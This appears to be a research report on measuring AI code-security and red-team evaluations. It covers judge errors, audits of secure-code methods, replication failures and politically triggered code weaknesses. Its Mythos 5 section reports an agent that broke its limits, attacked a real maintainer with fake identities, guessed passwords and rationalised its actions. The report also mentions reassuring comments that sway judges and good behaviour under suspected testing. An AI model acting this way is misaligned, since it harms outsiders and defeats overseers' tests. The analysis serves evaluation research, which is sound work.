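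Farinha also used DualGauge, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the results of running the code. He tested 59 Python tasks and checked many of the verdicts afterwards. In two tasks, the code had never run as intended, but GPT-4o read the code and marked every security test as passed. In another, the code blocked an SQL injection attack, but GPT-4o repeatedly failed to give a verdict, and the benchmark counts a missing verdict as a failure.

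GPT-4o made an especially clear mistake when it passed two versions of a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers. A security test gave each version an enormous input to see whether it would run endlessly. One version rejected the input in under a fifth of a second, but the other ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds.

Comments in the code can also sway a model judge. In two of 371 verdicts on code written with Farinha's requirements, GPT-4o explained a pass partly by pointing to a comment in which the coding model had cited one of the requirements. Such comments appeared in 42 of the 59 programs written with the requirements and in none of the others, so the error could only favour the programs written with them. Two verdicts are too few to change the result, but a coding model could learn to write reassuring comments if its training rewarded them. Testers can prevent the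 problem by deleting comments before judging.

### Human reviewers

Human experts can recognise flaws that no rule or attack covers and can consider where the code will run, so researchers often use them to check the other judges. Appen's *Security Benchmark* describes how the company had security experts record the type, location and severity of flaws in a set of test programs. Appen sells this kind of labelling, so it has an interest in presenting human labels as the standard.

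In the study by von Arx and colleagues, agreement was low among the expert reviewers who assessed whether the generated attacks covered a service thoroughly. The researchers say this is because nobody has defined when a security test is thorough enough. If they are right, adding more reviewers won't help much unless the reviewers first agree on a standard.

A reviewer may also have a stake in the answer. Farinha alone decided whether each failure was the fault of his requirements or of the benchmark, and Anthropic likewise reviewed the candidate breaks of its own model. Both disclosed this, but a stronger test would use outside reviewers who don't know which system produced which output.

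The biggest limitation of human review is the time it takes. Reading the 19,710 answers from IOActive's test at five minutes each would take more than 1,600 hours. Most teams therefore have people read only a sample, or only the outputs that an automatic judge has flagged. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* took the second approach, with researchers reading the logs and code whenever one of their modified tests reported a flaw. This removes false alarms, but finding flaws that the tests missed requires reading code that passed as well.

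### The 2026 audit of secure-code defences

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* is an audit of three methods that are supposed to make models write safer code. Tessa and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, chose methods that work in different ways:

- SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input that steers it towards secure code.
- SafeCoder, which PurpCode's makers used for comparison, gives the model extra training.
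- PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no more flaws.

They first repeated each method's original security test with altered prompts. One alteration turned instructions into a beginner's informal questions. Another reversed the security advice in comments, for example by telling the model to turn off input checks instead of adding them.

With one of its models, SVEN's original rate of secure code was 93.7%. It fell by about 13 points with reversed advice and by 9 with the beginner's questions. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89% to 80.6% with reversed advice, but only to 86.3% with the beginner's questions. The beginner's questions are the fairer test, since a model that turns off input checks when told to is arguably doing what the user asked.

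PromSec's score rose with every alteration, from 88% to as high as 98%, even when the prompt openly recommended insecure practices. Tessa and colleagues doubted that the code was getting safer, because the score came from Bandit alone and nobody had checked whether the altered programs still worked.

They then tested all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security. These results are for the unaltered prompts:

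| Verdict | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure, by CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure, by Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure, by GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Works and is secure, by unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Doesn't run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

All the percentages are shares of the programs each method should have produced. SVEN produced nothing for about 21% of them and SafeCoder for about 27%.

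One of PromSec's programs crashed when reading a web request in a way the request didn't support. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the program secure. Their ratings weren't exactly wrong, since it contained no recognisable vulnerability, but the program was useless. In another case, PromSec wrote working code but left out the function that the task specified by name.

With altered prompts, the share of programs that passed the unit tests fell further. SVEN's share fell to 1.3% with reversed advice and 2.1% with the beginner's questions. SafeCoder's fell to 2.8% and 1.3%, and PromSec's to 3.1% and 4.8%. CodeQL still rated more than 99% of PromSec's programs secure.

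The audit concludes that static analysis tools overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The tools do make these methods look better than they are, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the tools miss a flaw, because much of the difference can come from broken programs, which static analysis isn't designed to detect.

The results also don't prove that the defences broke the code. The audit doesn't report CodeSecEval scores for the same models without the defences, and some of the models were already poor at writing code. On a standard programming test, the largest of the SVEN models solved 18.6% of the tasks on its first try without SVEN and 16.9% with it. SVEN lowered that model's score by only 1.7 percentage points, so most of its failures would have happened anyway.

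The audit also gives a "consensus" score, which counts only programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy all the other judges. This score can't be higher than the unit-test score, yet the reported consensus scores of 7%, 10.2% and 15.5% are all higher than the unit-test scores in the table. One set of figures must contain an error. The unit-test results are safer to use because their categories add up correctly.

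GPT-4o came closest to the unit test results, but this is weak evidence that it is a good judge, because so few programs passed that a judge rejecting every program would have been off by only 3 to 13 points.

### Why separate tests of security and function mislead

*Position*, which the same team presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium with funding from the European Research Council, lists five pitfalls in research on secure code generation:

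1. Researchers test with cooperative, well-written prompts.
2. They measure security and function separately.
3. They rely on static analysis to decide what is secure.
4. Each team uses its own tasks and tools, so nobody can compare the results.
5. The field inherits wider problems of AI research, such as test answers leaking into training data.

It is a short position paper, and much of it is hypothesis. The second pitfall has the clearest support. Tessa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 71.9% of SVEN's code was secure but only 29.1% was both secure and working.

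Separate scores for security and functionality don't determine how many programs are both secure and working. Suppose 70% of a model's programs are secure and 30% work. The share that are both could be anywhere from 0%, if the working programs are exactly the insecure ones, to 30%, if every working program is secure. When the two scores come from different tasks, as they did for SVEN and SafeCoder, even these limits don't apply.

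SVEN also illustrates the fourth pitfall. Its security score was 93.7% in one test, 71.9% in another and 66.3% in a third, and all three relied at least partly on CodeQL. The tests used different tasks, so the scores don't show that SVEN got worse.

A test that checks whether code both works and is secure can still mislead if researchers report the wrong summary. Wang and colleagues subtract the share of answers that work and are secure from the share that work, and treat a smaller gap as better. By this measure, a model that never wrote a working program would have a perfect gap of zero. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to write safer code and tested it on 78 tasks involving types of flaw that were absent from its training. The share of answers that worked rose from 20.5% to 38.5%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. The gap therefore widened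 from about 13 to 19 points, even though the secure share of working answers rose from 37.5% to 50%.

### How a judge's errors change the reported rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can calculate the effect on the published rate. Let $p$ be the true share of outputs with a flaw, $s$ the share of real flaws that the judge catches, and $c$ the share of sound outputs that it correctly passes. The rate that the judge reports is

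$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term is the flaws it catches and the second is its false alarms.

The values in the following examples are hypothetical. Suppose a judge flags 90% of flawed programs and passes 92% of sound ones, and 190 of 1,000 programs are flawed. The judge correctly flags 171 programs and wrongly flags about 65 of the 810 sound ones, so it reports a flaw rate of 23.6% when the true rate is 19%.

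If the true rate rises to 27.2%, the reported rate rises to 30.3%. The true increase of 8.2 points is reported as 6.7, which is too small but in the right direction, because a judge with fixed error rates multiplies every difference by $s + c - 1$, which is 0.82 here.

The distortion is much worse if the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions. Suppose the true rate stays at 19%, but in the second condition the judge passes only 82% of sound code. The reported rate rises from 23.6% to 31.7%, about 8 points, although the code is no less secure. This could happen if a change to the prompt made the model write in an unusual style that the judge mistook for a flaw. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error would be the same in every batch.

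False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the same judge catches 9 and wrongly flags about 79 others. The measured failure rate is then 8.8%, and roughly nine in ten flags are false. The measured rate would be 8% even for a model that never failed.

When the error rates are known, researchers can work backwards to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

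To estimate $s$ and $c$, researchers need experts to label a random sample of both the outputs the judge passed and those it flagged. They should do this separately for each condition or model they compare, because a single overall accuracy figure could hide changes in the judge's accuracy that create a false difference between them.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Attack success rates depend on the judge, the requests, the attacker's skill, the safeguards in place and the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 against attacks that Gray Swan's system adapted as it went along. In coding tasks, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. When the model operated a computer with extended thinking on, the rate was 0% after 200 attempts.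 In Gray Swan's public contest, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

These figures could all be correct, but they count different things, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues warn about. The formula for independent attempts can't convert one rate into another. For a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the actual rate for a hundred was 63%. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker succeeds on those early and keeps failing on the rest. The rate for a hundred attempts therefore has to come from a test with a hundred attempts.

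Two teams could run the same attacks the same number of times but define success differently. In JAWS-Bench, the attack success rate was 61% when the model only had to accept the request, but 27% when the code had to run. With a judge like the one PurpCode replaced, a model that explained a security concept could have a higher attack success rate than one that refused, even though the explanation gave an attacker no more help.

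## Why do repeated tests give different results?

Two teams that use the same judge and definition of success can still report different rates. The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and its developer may have changed it between the two tests. The second team may also have had to guess the first team's prompts.

### What can change between two runs

A language model usually writes with some randomness, so two runs of one test will rarely give exactly the same rate. How far apart they land depends on the number of prompts. If a test has $n$ prompts and a share $p$ of the answers fail, then about 95% of the time two runs will differ by no more than

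$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 150 prompts and a failure rate of 40%, two runs can differ by 11 percentage points by chance, so a fall from 40% to 30% could be chance alone. This estimate is cautious because it treats every answer as an independent draw. When both runs use the same prompts, the two rates tend to be closer because some prompts fail every time and others never do.

Developers update hosted models and their filters, so someone who repeats a July test in October may be testing a different system, and outsiders usually can't access the July version. Downloaded weights don't have this problem because the file stays the same. Results from them are easier to repeat, but may be weaker evidence about the product most people use, because raw weights come without the filters a company puts around its own service.

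Tests can give different results when they use different system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer or tester places before the user's request. In one experiment described below, the system prompt told the models to output only complete source code, without comments. A model that follows that instruction can't warn the user about a risk or ask what the program is for. Another team could send the same requests without the system prompt and get different programs.

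Some testers withhold their prompts because the prompts are dangerous, so anyone who wants to check the finding has to write new ones. If the new prompts work, they support the original claim. A failure is harder to interpret, because the original claim may have been wrong, the new prompts may be worse, or the developer may have fixed the problem.

### GitHub Copilot in 2021 and afterwards

In 2021, for *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a natural completion could easily contain a known type of flaw. They collected 1,689 programs in Python, C and Verilog, a hardware design language, and checked most of them with CodeQL. About 40% were vulnerable, a figure that Morkonda and colleagues and many others still cite.

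Majdinasab and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, which they call a targeted replication. They kept only the Python scenarios and used newer versions of both Copilot and CodeQL. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. (The starting figure is lower than 40% because it leaves out C and Verilog.)

The replication confirms the main finding, since a newer Copilot still wrote vulnerable code in more than a quarter of cases, but it is much weaker evidence that Copilot had improved by nine percentage points. The version of CodeQL used to check the code had also changed, and a new version can miss flaws that the old one caught or stop raising false alarms. Running the new CodeQL on the 2021 programs would separate the two effects, if those programs are still available. The result doesn't show what happened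 to Copilot's C code. It also doesn't show how often Copilot wrote flawed code in everyday work, because Pearce and colleagues had chosen scenarios likely to produce flaws.

Other researchers later turned the 2021 scenarios into LLMSecEval, a set of 150 requests in plain English. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools 81 Python prompts from this set. They added GPT-4o as a second judge because the CodeQL rules, even after an update, found no examples of six of the 12 types of flaw. The high rate of serious flaws they found can't show whether AI-written code had become less safe since 2021, because they used a different judge for half the types of flaw, different models, and requests in English instead of unfinished code.

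### Removing one phrase at a time

*The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, July 2026) used the same 150 requests to measure the effect of small changes in wording. The researchers used a program to split each request into grammatical parts. They then made many versions of the request, each missing one part, which could be a single word or a whole clause. This gave 4,320 shortened requests for each of three programming languages.

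The researchers, all at universities, sent the requests to three open-weight models and scanned the programs with CodeQL. They chose open weights so others could rerun the experiment on exactly the same models, and they published their data and scripts.

C programs almost never failed, and Java programs failed about 5% to 10% of the time. Python had the highest rates:

| Model | Vulnerable Python programs, full requests | Vulnerable Python programs, shortened requests |
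| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion) | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 (72 billion) | 37.3% | 39.1% |

The paper's text describes the shortened Python requests as less risky than the full ones, but its counts, shown here, indicate that they were slightly riskier. Each rate for full requests comes from only 150 programs, so its margin of error is about eight points.

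Cicalese and colleagues report much larger effects for particular parts of a request. In Python, 70% to 85% of programs were vulnerable when the request was missing a phrase built on a word such as "how". These percentages are consistent with a group of only 27 shortened requests per model, with 19, 21 and 23 vulnerable programs. Rates were often near 100% when the removed text came from the sixth sentence or later. They conclude that the ends of prompts carry information that keeps code safe.

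The comparison doesn't establish that cutting a phrase from the sixth sentence causes flaws. Only long requests have a sixth sentence, and they may describe programs that are harder to write safely. If a model writes a vulnerable program for a certain long request every time, with or without the missing phrase, then every cut to its last sentence will appear to cause a flaw. The statistical tests compared cuts in one position with cuts in all other positions, but the useful comparison is between each shortened request and its full version.

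The Java results for Phi-4 show how much the choice of baseline matters. The rate of vulnerable code after cuts to a request's opening sentence was 8.55%, which was 2.3 times the rate after cuts elsewhere but slightly below the 9.17% for full requests.

Some cuts also change what the user is asking for. If "who is logged in" is cut from a request for "a page that shows the orders of the customer who is logged in", a page that shows anyone's orders arguably does what the user asked. LLMSecEval's requests about storing passwords mention that the program should hash them (scramble them irreversibly), so cutting that phrase removes a security requirement.

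The team repeated the experiment on 109 full and 353 shortened requests, with three programs for each, to check whether chance had produced their results, and saw the same patterns. The repeat makes random variation a less likely explanation, but it has the same problem with long requests as the original. The data are public, so anyone can pair each shortened request with its full version and measure how much of the effect remains.

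For other testers, the practical lesson is to copy prompts exactly. A paraphrase that drops half a sentence may be a different test.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A finding may also need checking even when everyone agrees that it happened. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules.

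UK AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the tested models differed from the public versions. An error in some of the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. According to AISI, the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent broke the limits even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

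During the run, Mythos 5 had labelled the maintainer a "persona", as if they were a character in the exercise. If this was a genuine mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the episode with different information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the replies from the outside world. They ran each version 25 times.

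| What the replay changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real | Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs |
| Also added a section telling the model not to attack | Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue | With about four clarifications or more, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope |
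| Put six other models in the same position | Five often continued the attack although, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people; Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked |
| Asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person | Only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between answers and actions |

"Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

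The first row is strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation. The original summary had described real people as simulated. The researchers replaced that language with neutral wording in every version, so even the replays without clarifications started from more accurate notes than the model had in July. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was using "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the view that the maintainer wasn't real. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it comes from what the models wrote about themselves, and AISI had no details of how Anthropic trained them.

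In the last row, a small change to the question's wording removed most or all of the gap for three of the models. Researchers testing those models could therefore have reported either a gap or little to none, depending on which wording they used.

The replays begin when Mythos 5 is about to submit the code, so they don't measure how often it starts an attack. In the original test, it took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The same model's rates of 21%, 60% and 100% differ because the tests began at different points and counted different actions.

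The new scenarios suggest that the incident wasn't a one-off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and four other models in 1% or less. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attempted delivery more often if those runs had continued. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently when the results are real. Opus 5, one of the models tested, also ran the simulations and classified the results, so any errors in its classifications would affect all the rates.

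Anthropic analysed the incident separately and published on the same day as AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic also examined the other eight runs, and that in six of them Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had not communicated, because they shared and discussed findings as they worked.

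Anthropic and AISI differ on why the newer models did better. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models. AISI's caution seems right, since both explanations predict the same low rates of misbehaviour. Settling the question would take scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, not more runs of the same ones.

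### What a report must disclose

In each of these cases, an outsider's ability to check the result depended on quite mundane details. A report that others can repeat needs to give:

- the model's exact version, the dates of the test, and whether the testers used an app, a paid interface or downloaded weights
- which filters and other safeguards were on
- the system prompt, the tools the model had, and any summary or files it started from
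- the exact prompts, or a statement of how many are missing and why
- the settings for randomness and reasoning, any limits on length, and the number of attempts, including failed ones
- the judge, its version and its definition of success
- the outputs themselves

For insecure code, the outputs may be the most useful item to include, even though they take up space. A hosted model may be gone in a year, but a new judge can still re-examine the old result if the programs were saved. The Copilot comparison requires this kind of re-examination.

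Järviniemi and colleagues disclose most of these things, including the number of runs for each model, the reasoning settings and the edited summary. They redact details that could identify the maintainer or the exercise. An outsider could build a similar test from their report but couldn't repeat the same one.

### Who should see the dangerous parts

Researchers can publish their tests for insecure code with little risk to safety. A request for a login page is harmless, so Cicalese and colleagues could publish everything, which allows others to correct their weakest comparison. One drawback is that developers may train later models on the published prompts.

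In jailbreaks and prompt injection, the prompt itself is the attack. Publishing it in full would let any researcher check the claim, but it would also let attackers use the prompt before the developer has a fix.

Sharing the prompt privately with the developer avoids most of that danger. The developer can check its logs and repair the fault, but everyone else has to accept its account. After the repair, outsiders can't repeat the test on the live service, even if the prompt later becomes public.

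A trusted third party can check the full record without making it public. In the Mythos 5 case, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could see redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

The independence of such a review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR review of a different Anthropic document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. However, they had only Anthropic's own report to work from, so they could assess its reasoning but couldn't check the evidence behind it. METR expects different terms in future.

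For a dangerous prompt, it is probably best to share different material through each of the three channels. The finder publishes the method, settings and success rates, and gives the prompt to the developer immediately. A third party gets the prompt, the outputs, access to the original version of the model, and the right to publish its verdict without the developer's approval. Access to the original version is the hardest to secure, because only the developer can keep an old hosted model running.

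## Do some models write weaker code for particular customers?

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote more vulnerable code when its instructions mentioned Tibet or other subjects politically sensitive in China. If that is right, a customer Beijing dislikes could get a weaker program than another customer who sent the same request. Three other teams have since tested this claim or a similar one. One found no effect. The other two found an effect in other models, using different customers and judges, so CrowdStrike's claim about DeepSeek-R1 is still unsettled.

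### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a one-sentence system prompt telling the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike changed only the end of that sentence. The ending could name a kind of organisation ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"), both or neither. R1 answered every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers. CrowdStrike ran the public R1 weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's own app can't explain the results.

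R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

The judge was another language model, which scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person independently scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was right 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. Because the sample was small, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. If it rated secure code as secure about ten percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned Tibet, that alone would produce the whole gap.

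R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning and found that the model often planned a full answer and then declined in one sentence. The refusals are better evidence than the vulnerability rates that the customer's identity changes R1's behaviour, because a refusal is easy to recognise. But they also make the vulnerability rates harder to interpret, because if a model refuses nearly half of one customer's requests, the code it does write may come from a different mix of tasks. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted refusals.

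In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group, in a prompt that combined several of the triggers. R1 built a working site with an admin panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. In 35% of the repeats, it stored passwords with weak hashing or none. A football fan club's website had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repeats, so the result is more of an illustration than a measurement.

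According to Lawfare, a Western open model wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time without any trigger words, but CrowdStrike didn't publish the Western models' rates with them. It's therefore unclear whether Western models react to the same words. Perhaps the words "industrial control system" make any model's code a little worse.

### How much can 250 answers show?

Each version of the prompt got 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). To test whether a gap could be chance, one divides it by its standard error, where 0.231 is the average of the two rates:

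$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.190}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.231 \times 0.769 / 250}} \approx 2.2$$

If the trigger had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had planned to compare only these two prompts, but it had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. Even if no trigger had any effect, three or four versions should differ from the baseline by this much. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest CrowdStrike found, since its summary describes increases of "up to 50%". If all the answers were independent, the largest of 120 increases would be at least this big by chance about a third of the time.

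CrowdStrike's data may contain better evidence than its headline number. Its published list has 13 named organisations, 12 contexts and nine places or groups (counting "none" as an option in each of the last two). If CrowdStrike tested each organisation on its own and paired every context with every place or group, that makes $13 + 12 \times 9 = 121$ versions, which is the number it tested. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers. Comparing those with the 3,000 answers to versions that name no place would usually detect a difference as small as three points.

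CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. It may have based this on a pooled comparison of that kind, but it published neither the pooled rates nor the statistical test. A task-by-task comparison could also be more convincing than the calculation above, because every version used the same 50 tasks.

### The failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. Their account is by gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They made four attempts:

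1. They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and with a control prompt. A model judge scored the code from 1 to 5.
2. They replaced the judge's scale with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw, such as SQL injection.
3. They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally even when the prompt was far more hostile to the Chinese government, and began refusing only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".
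4. They ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that CrowdStrike itself had made with Meta, and used static analysis as the judge.

None of the attempts showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. The researchers warn that their approach may be the reason, since CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment and neither researcher had a background in security.

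Their first attempt was also too small. It had 100 answers per condition, and the chance of detecting an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported depends heavily on that number:

| Answers per condition | Chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 28% |
| 250 | 59% |
| 500 | 87% |

If CrowdStrike was right, a test with 100 answers per condition would miss the effect nearly three times out of four. CrowdStrike's own sample size gives only a 59% chance of detecting it, so even an exact repeat of its experiment could easily fail. These figures assume that the answers are independent. Five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the real chance of detecting an effect that holds for coding in general is probably lower.

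Another problem with the first attempt was that the judge rated about 85% of R1's answers vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. A rise from 19% to 27.2% multiplies the odds of a vulnerable answer by 1.6. The same multiplication would raise 85% to only 90%, and a test with 100 answers per condition would detect that increase about one time in five.

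It isn't clear why one team measured 19% and the other 85%. A commenter first suspected the task or the judge, then read some of the answers and concluded that R1 really was writing insecure code. gersonkroiz counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. CrowdStrike doesn't state its cut-off and didn't publish its 50 tasks or the judge's instructions, and any of these could explain the difference.

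The fourth attempt is the most informative. If each condition got all 282 samples and the baseline was near 19%, this attempt would probably have detected a rise of ten percentage points or more. Its result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against the 8.2-point rise that CrowdStrike reported.

### Booz Allen's five models

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code each model wrote for a US government customer with the code it wrote for nobody in particular. It also covers how often the models refused US government tasks on subjects that are sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matches the refusal rates to the models:

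| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals of China-related government tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. The company also sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, so it could benefit from alarm about these models.

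The 130% increase is hard to interpret without the baseline score. A rise from 0.1 to 0.23 and a rise from 1 to 2.3 are both 130% increases. Booz Allen charts an aggregate vulnerability score but doesn't give its formula or any margin of error. According to Help Net Security, Kimi had the lowest score of the five models, including Claude, so the ban would exclude the model that did best on this measure.

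The sample size is also unclear. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, only 1,016 of which received a vulnerability score. Booz Allen attributes the gap to refusals, but they can't be the whole reason, because about 70% of the runs have no score and the five models refused only 35% of requests on average even on the politically charged tasks. Some of the unscored runs were probably audits of existing code or tests designed only to count refusals. The 1,016 scored answers come to about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the study's 27 triggers if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons may have had more, but it doesn't say how many answers the 130% figure is based on.

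The researchers judged the code using static analysis, a model reviewer, and a search for suspicious patterns, as one of them explains in the webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. None of these methods involves attacking the running program. Booz Allen says standard security scanners missed many of the flaws, so the model reviewer presumably found them, but the company hasn't published a check of that reviewer's accuracy. It did tell Fox News that its analysts verified some of the results by hand.

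### Personas that ask for security

Some of the prompts being compared differed in more than the customer. For its experiments on writing, auditing and modifying code, Booz Allen replaced the single line about the customer with a backstory of several sentences. The neutral version described the model only as a senior software engineer. In the American version, the engineer worked for a defence contractor on classified systems, had to meet named government security standards, and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code".

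A model that wrote safer code for the American persona may simply have been following the request for security, which could explain some or all of Claude's improvement. In the webinar, the researcher said Claude wrote a lot more code when the customer was a US agency, and guessed that the extra code was meant to meet federal security frameworks.

Booz Allen reported a 130% rise in flaws when Qwen3-Coder was given a persona that demanded hardened code. Such a rise would be surprising, because that demand ought to reduce the number of flaws. It would be less surprising if the persona also led Qwen to write longer programs, which have more places for a flaw, but Booz Allen doesn't say how long the programs were.

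It is also unclear whether the 130% came from the backstory. The chart's title refers to a "persona", a heading above it refers to a "trigger", and the example prompt below it contains only the single line.

Booz Allen also wrote personas for an engineer at a Chinese company with equally strict Chinese standards and a matching American telecoms engineer. Comparing these two would be fairer because they differ mainly in nationality, but the published results include no scores for them.

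Booz Allen could have tested CrowdStrike's claim more directly. Its triggers included a financial institution based in Tibet, and its tasks included processing PayPal payments in PHP. Both closely match an example from CrowdStrike's study. Booz Allen may therefore have unpublished results that come closest to a replication on a newer DeepSeek model, but it reports only that some sensitive topics led to strong refusals or noticeably more vulnerable code.

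### Did the Chinese models always refuse?

Booz Allen paired its requests to test whether refusals were about China or about government work in general. For example, one request asked for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and the other asked for a tool to detect a Russian one. This is a good design because a model that refuses only the first request isn't refusing security work in general. Booz Allen reports that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese version "in all cases".

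The company's own refusal rates contradict this. If the rates cover only requests about China, all four Chinese models should be at 100%, and none is. The appendix lists 11 requests about China and nine about Russia, so if the rates cover both kinds, all four models should be at about 55%. Qwen's 54% fits that, but DeepSeek's 8%, Kimi's 32% and MiniMax's 80% don't. The appendix also says the pattern held "across all five vendors", but only four of the five are Chinese.

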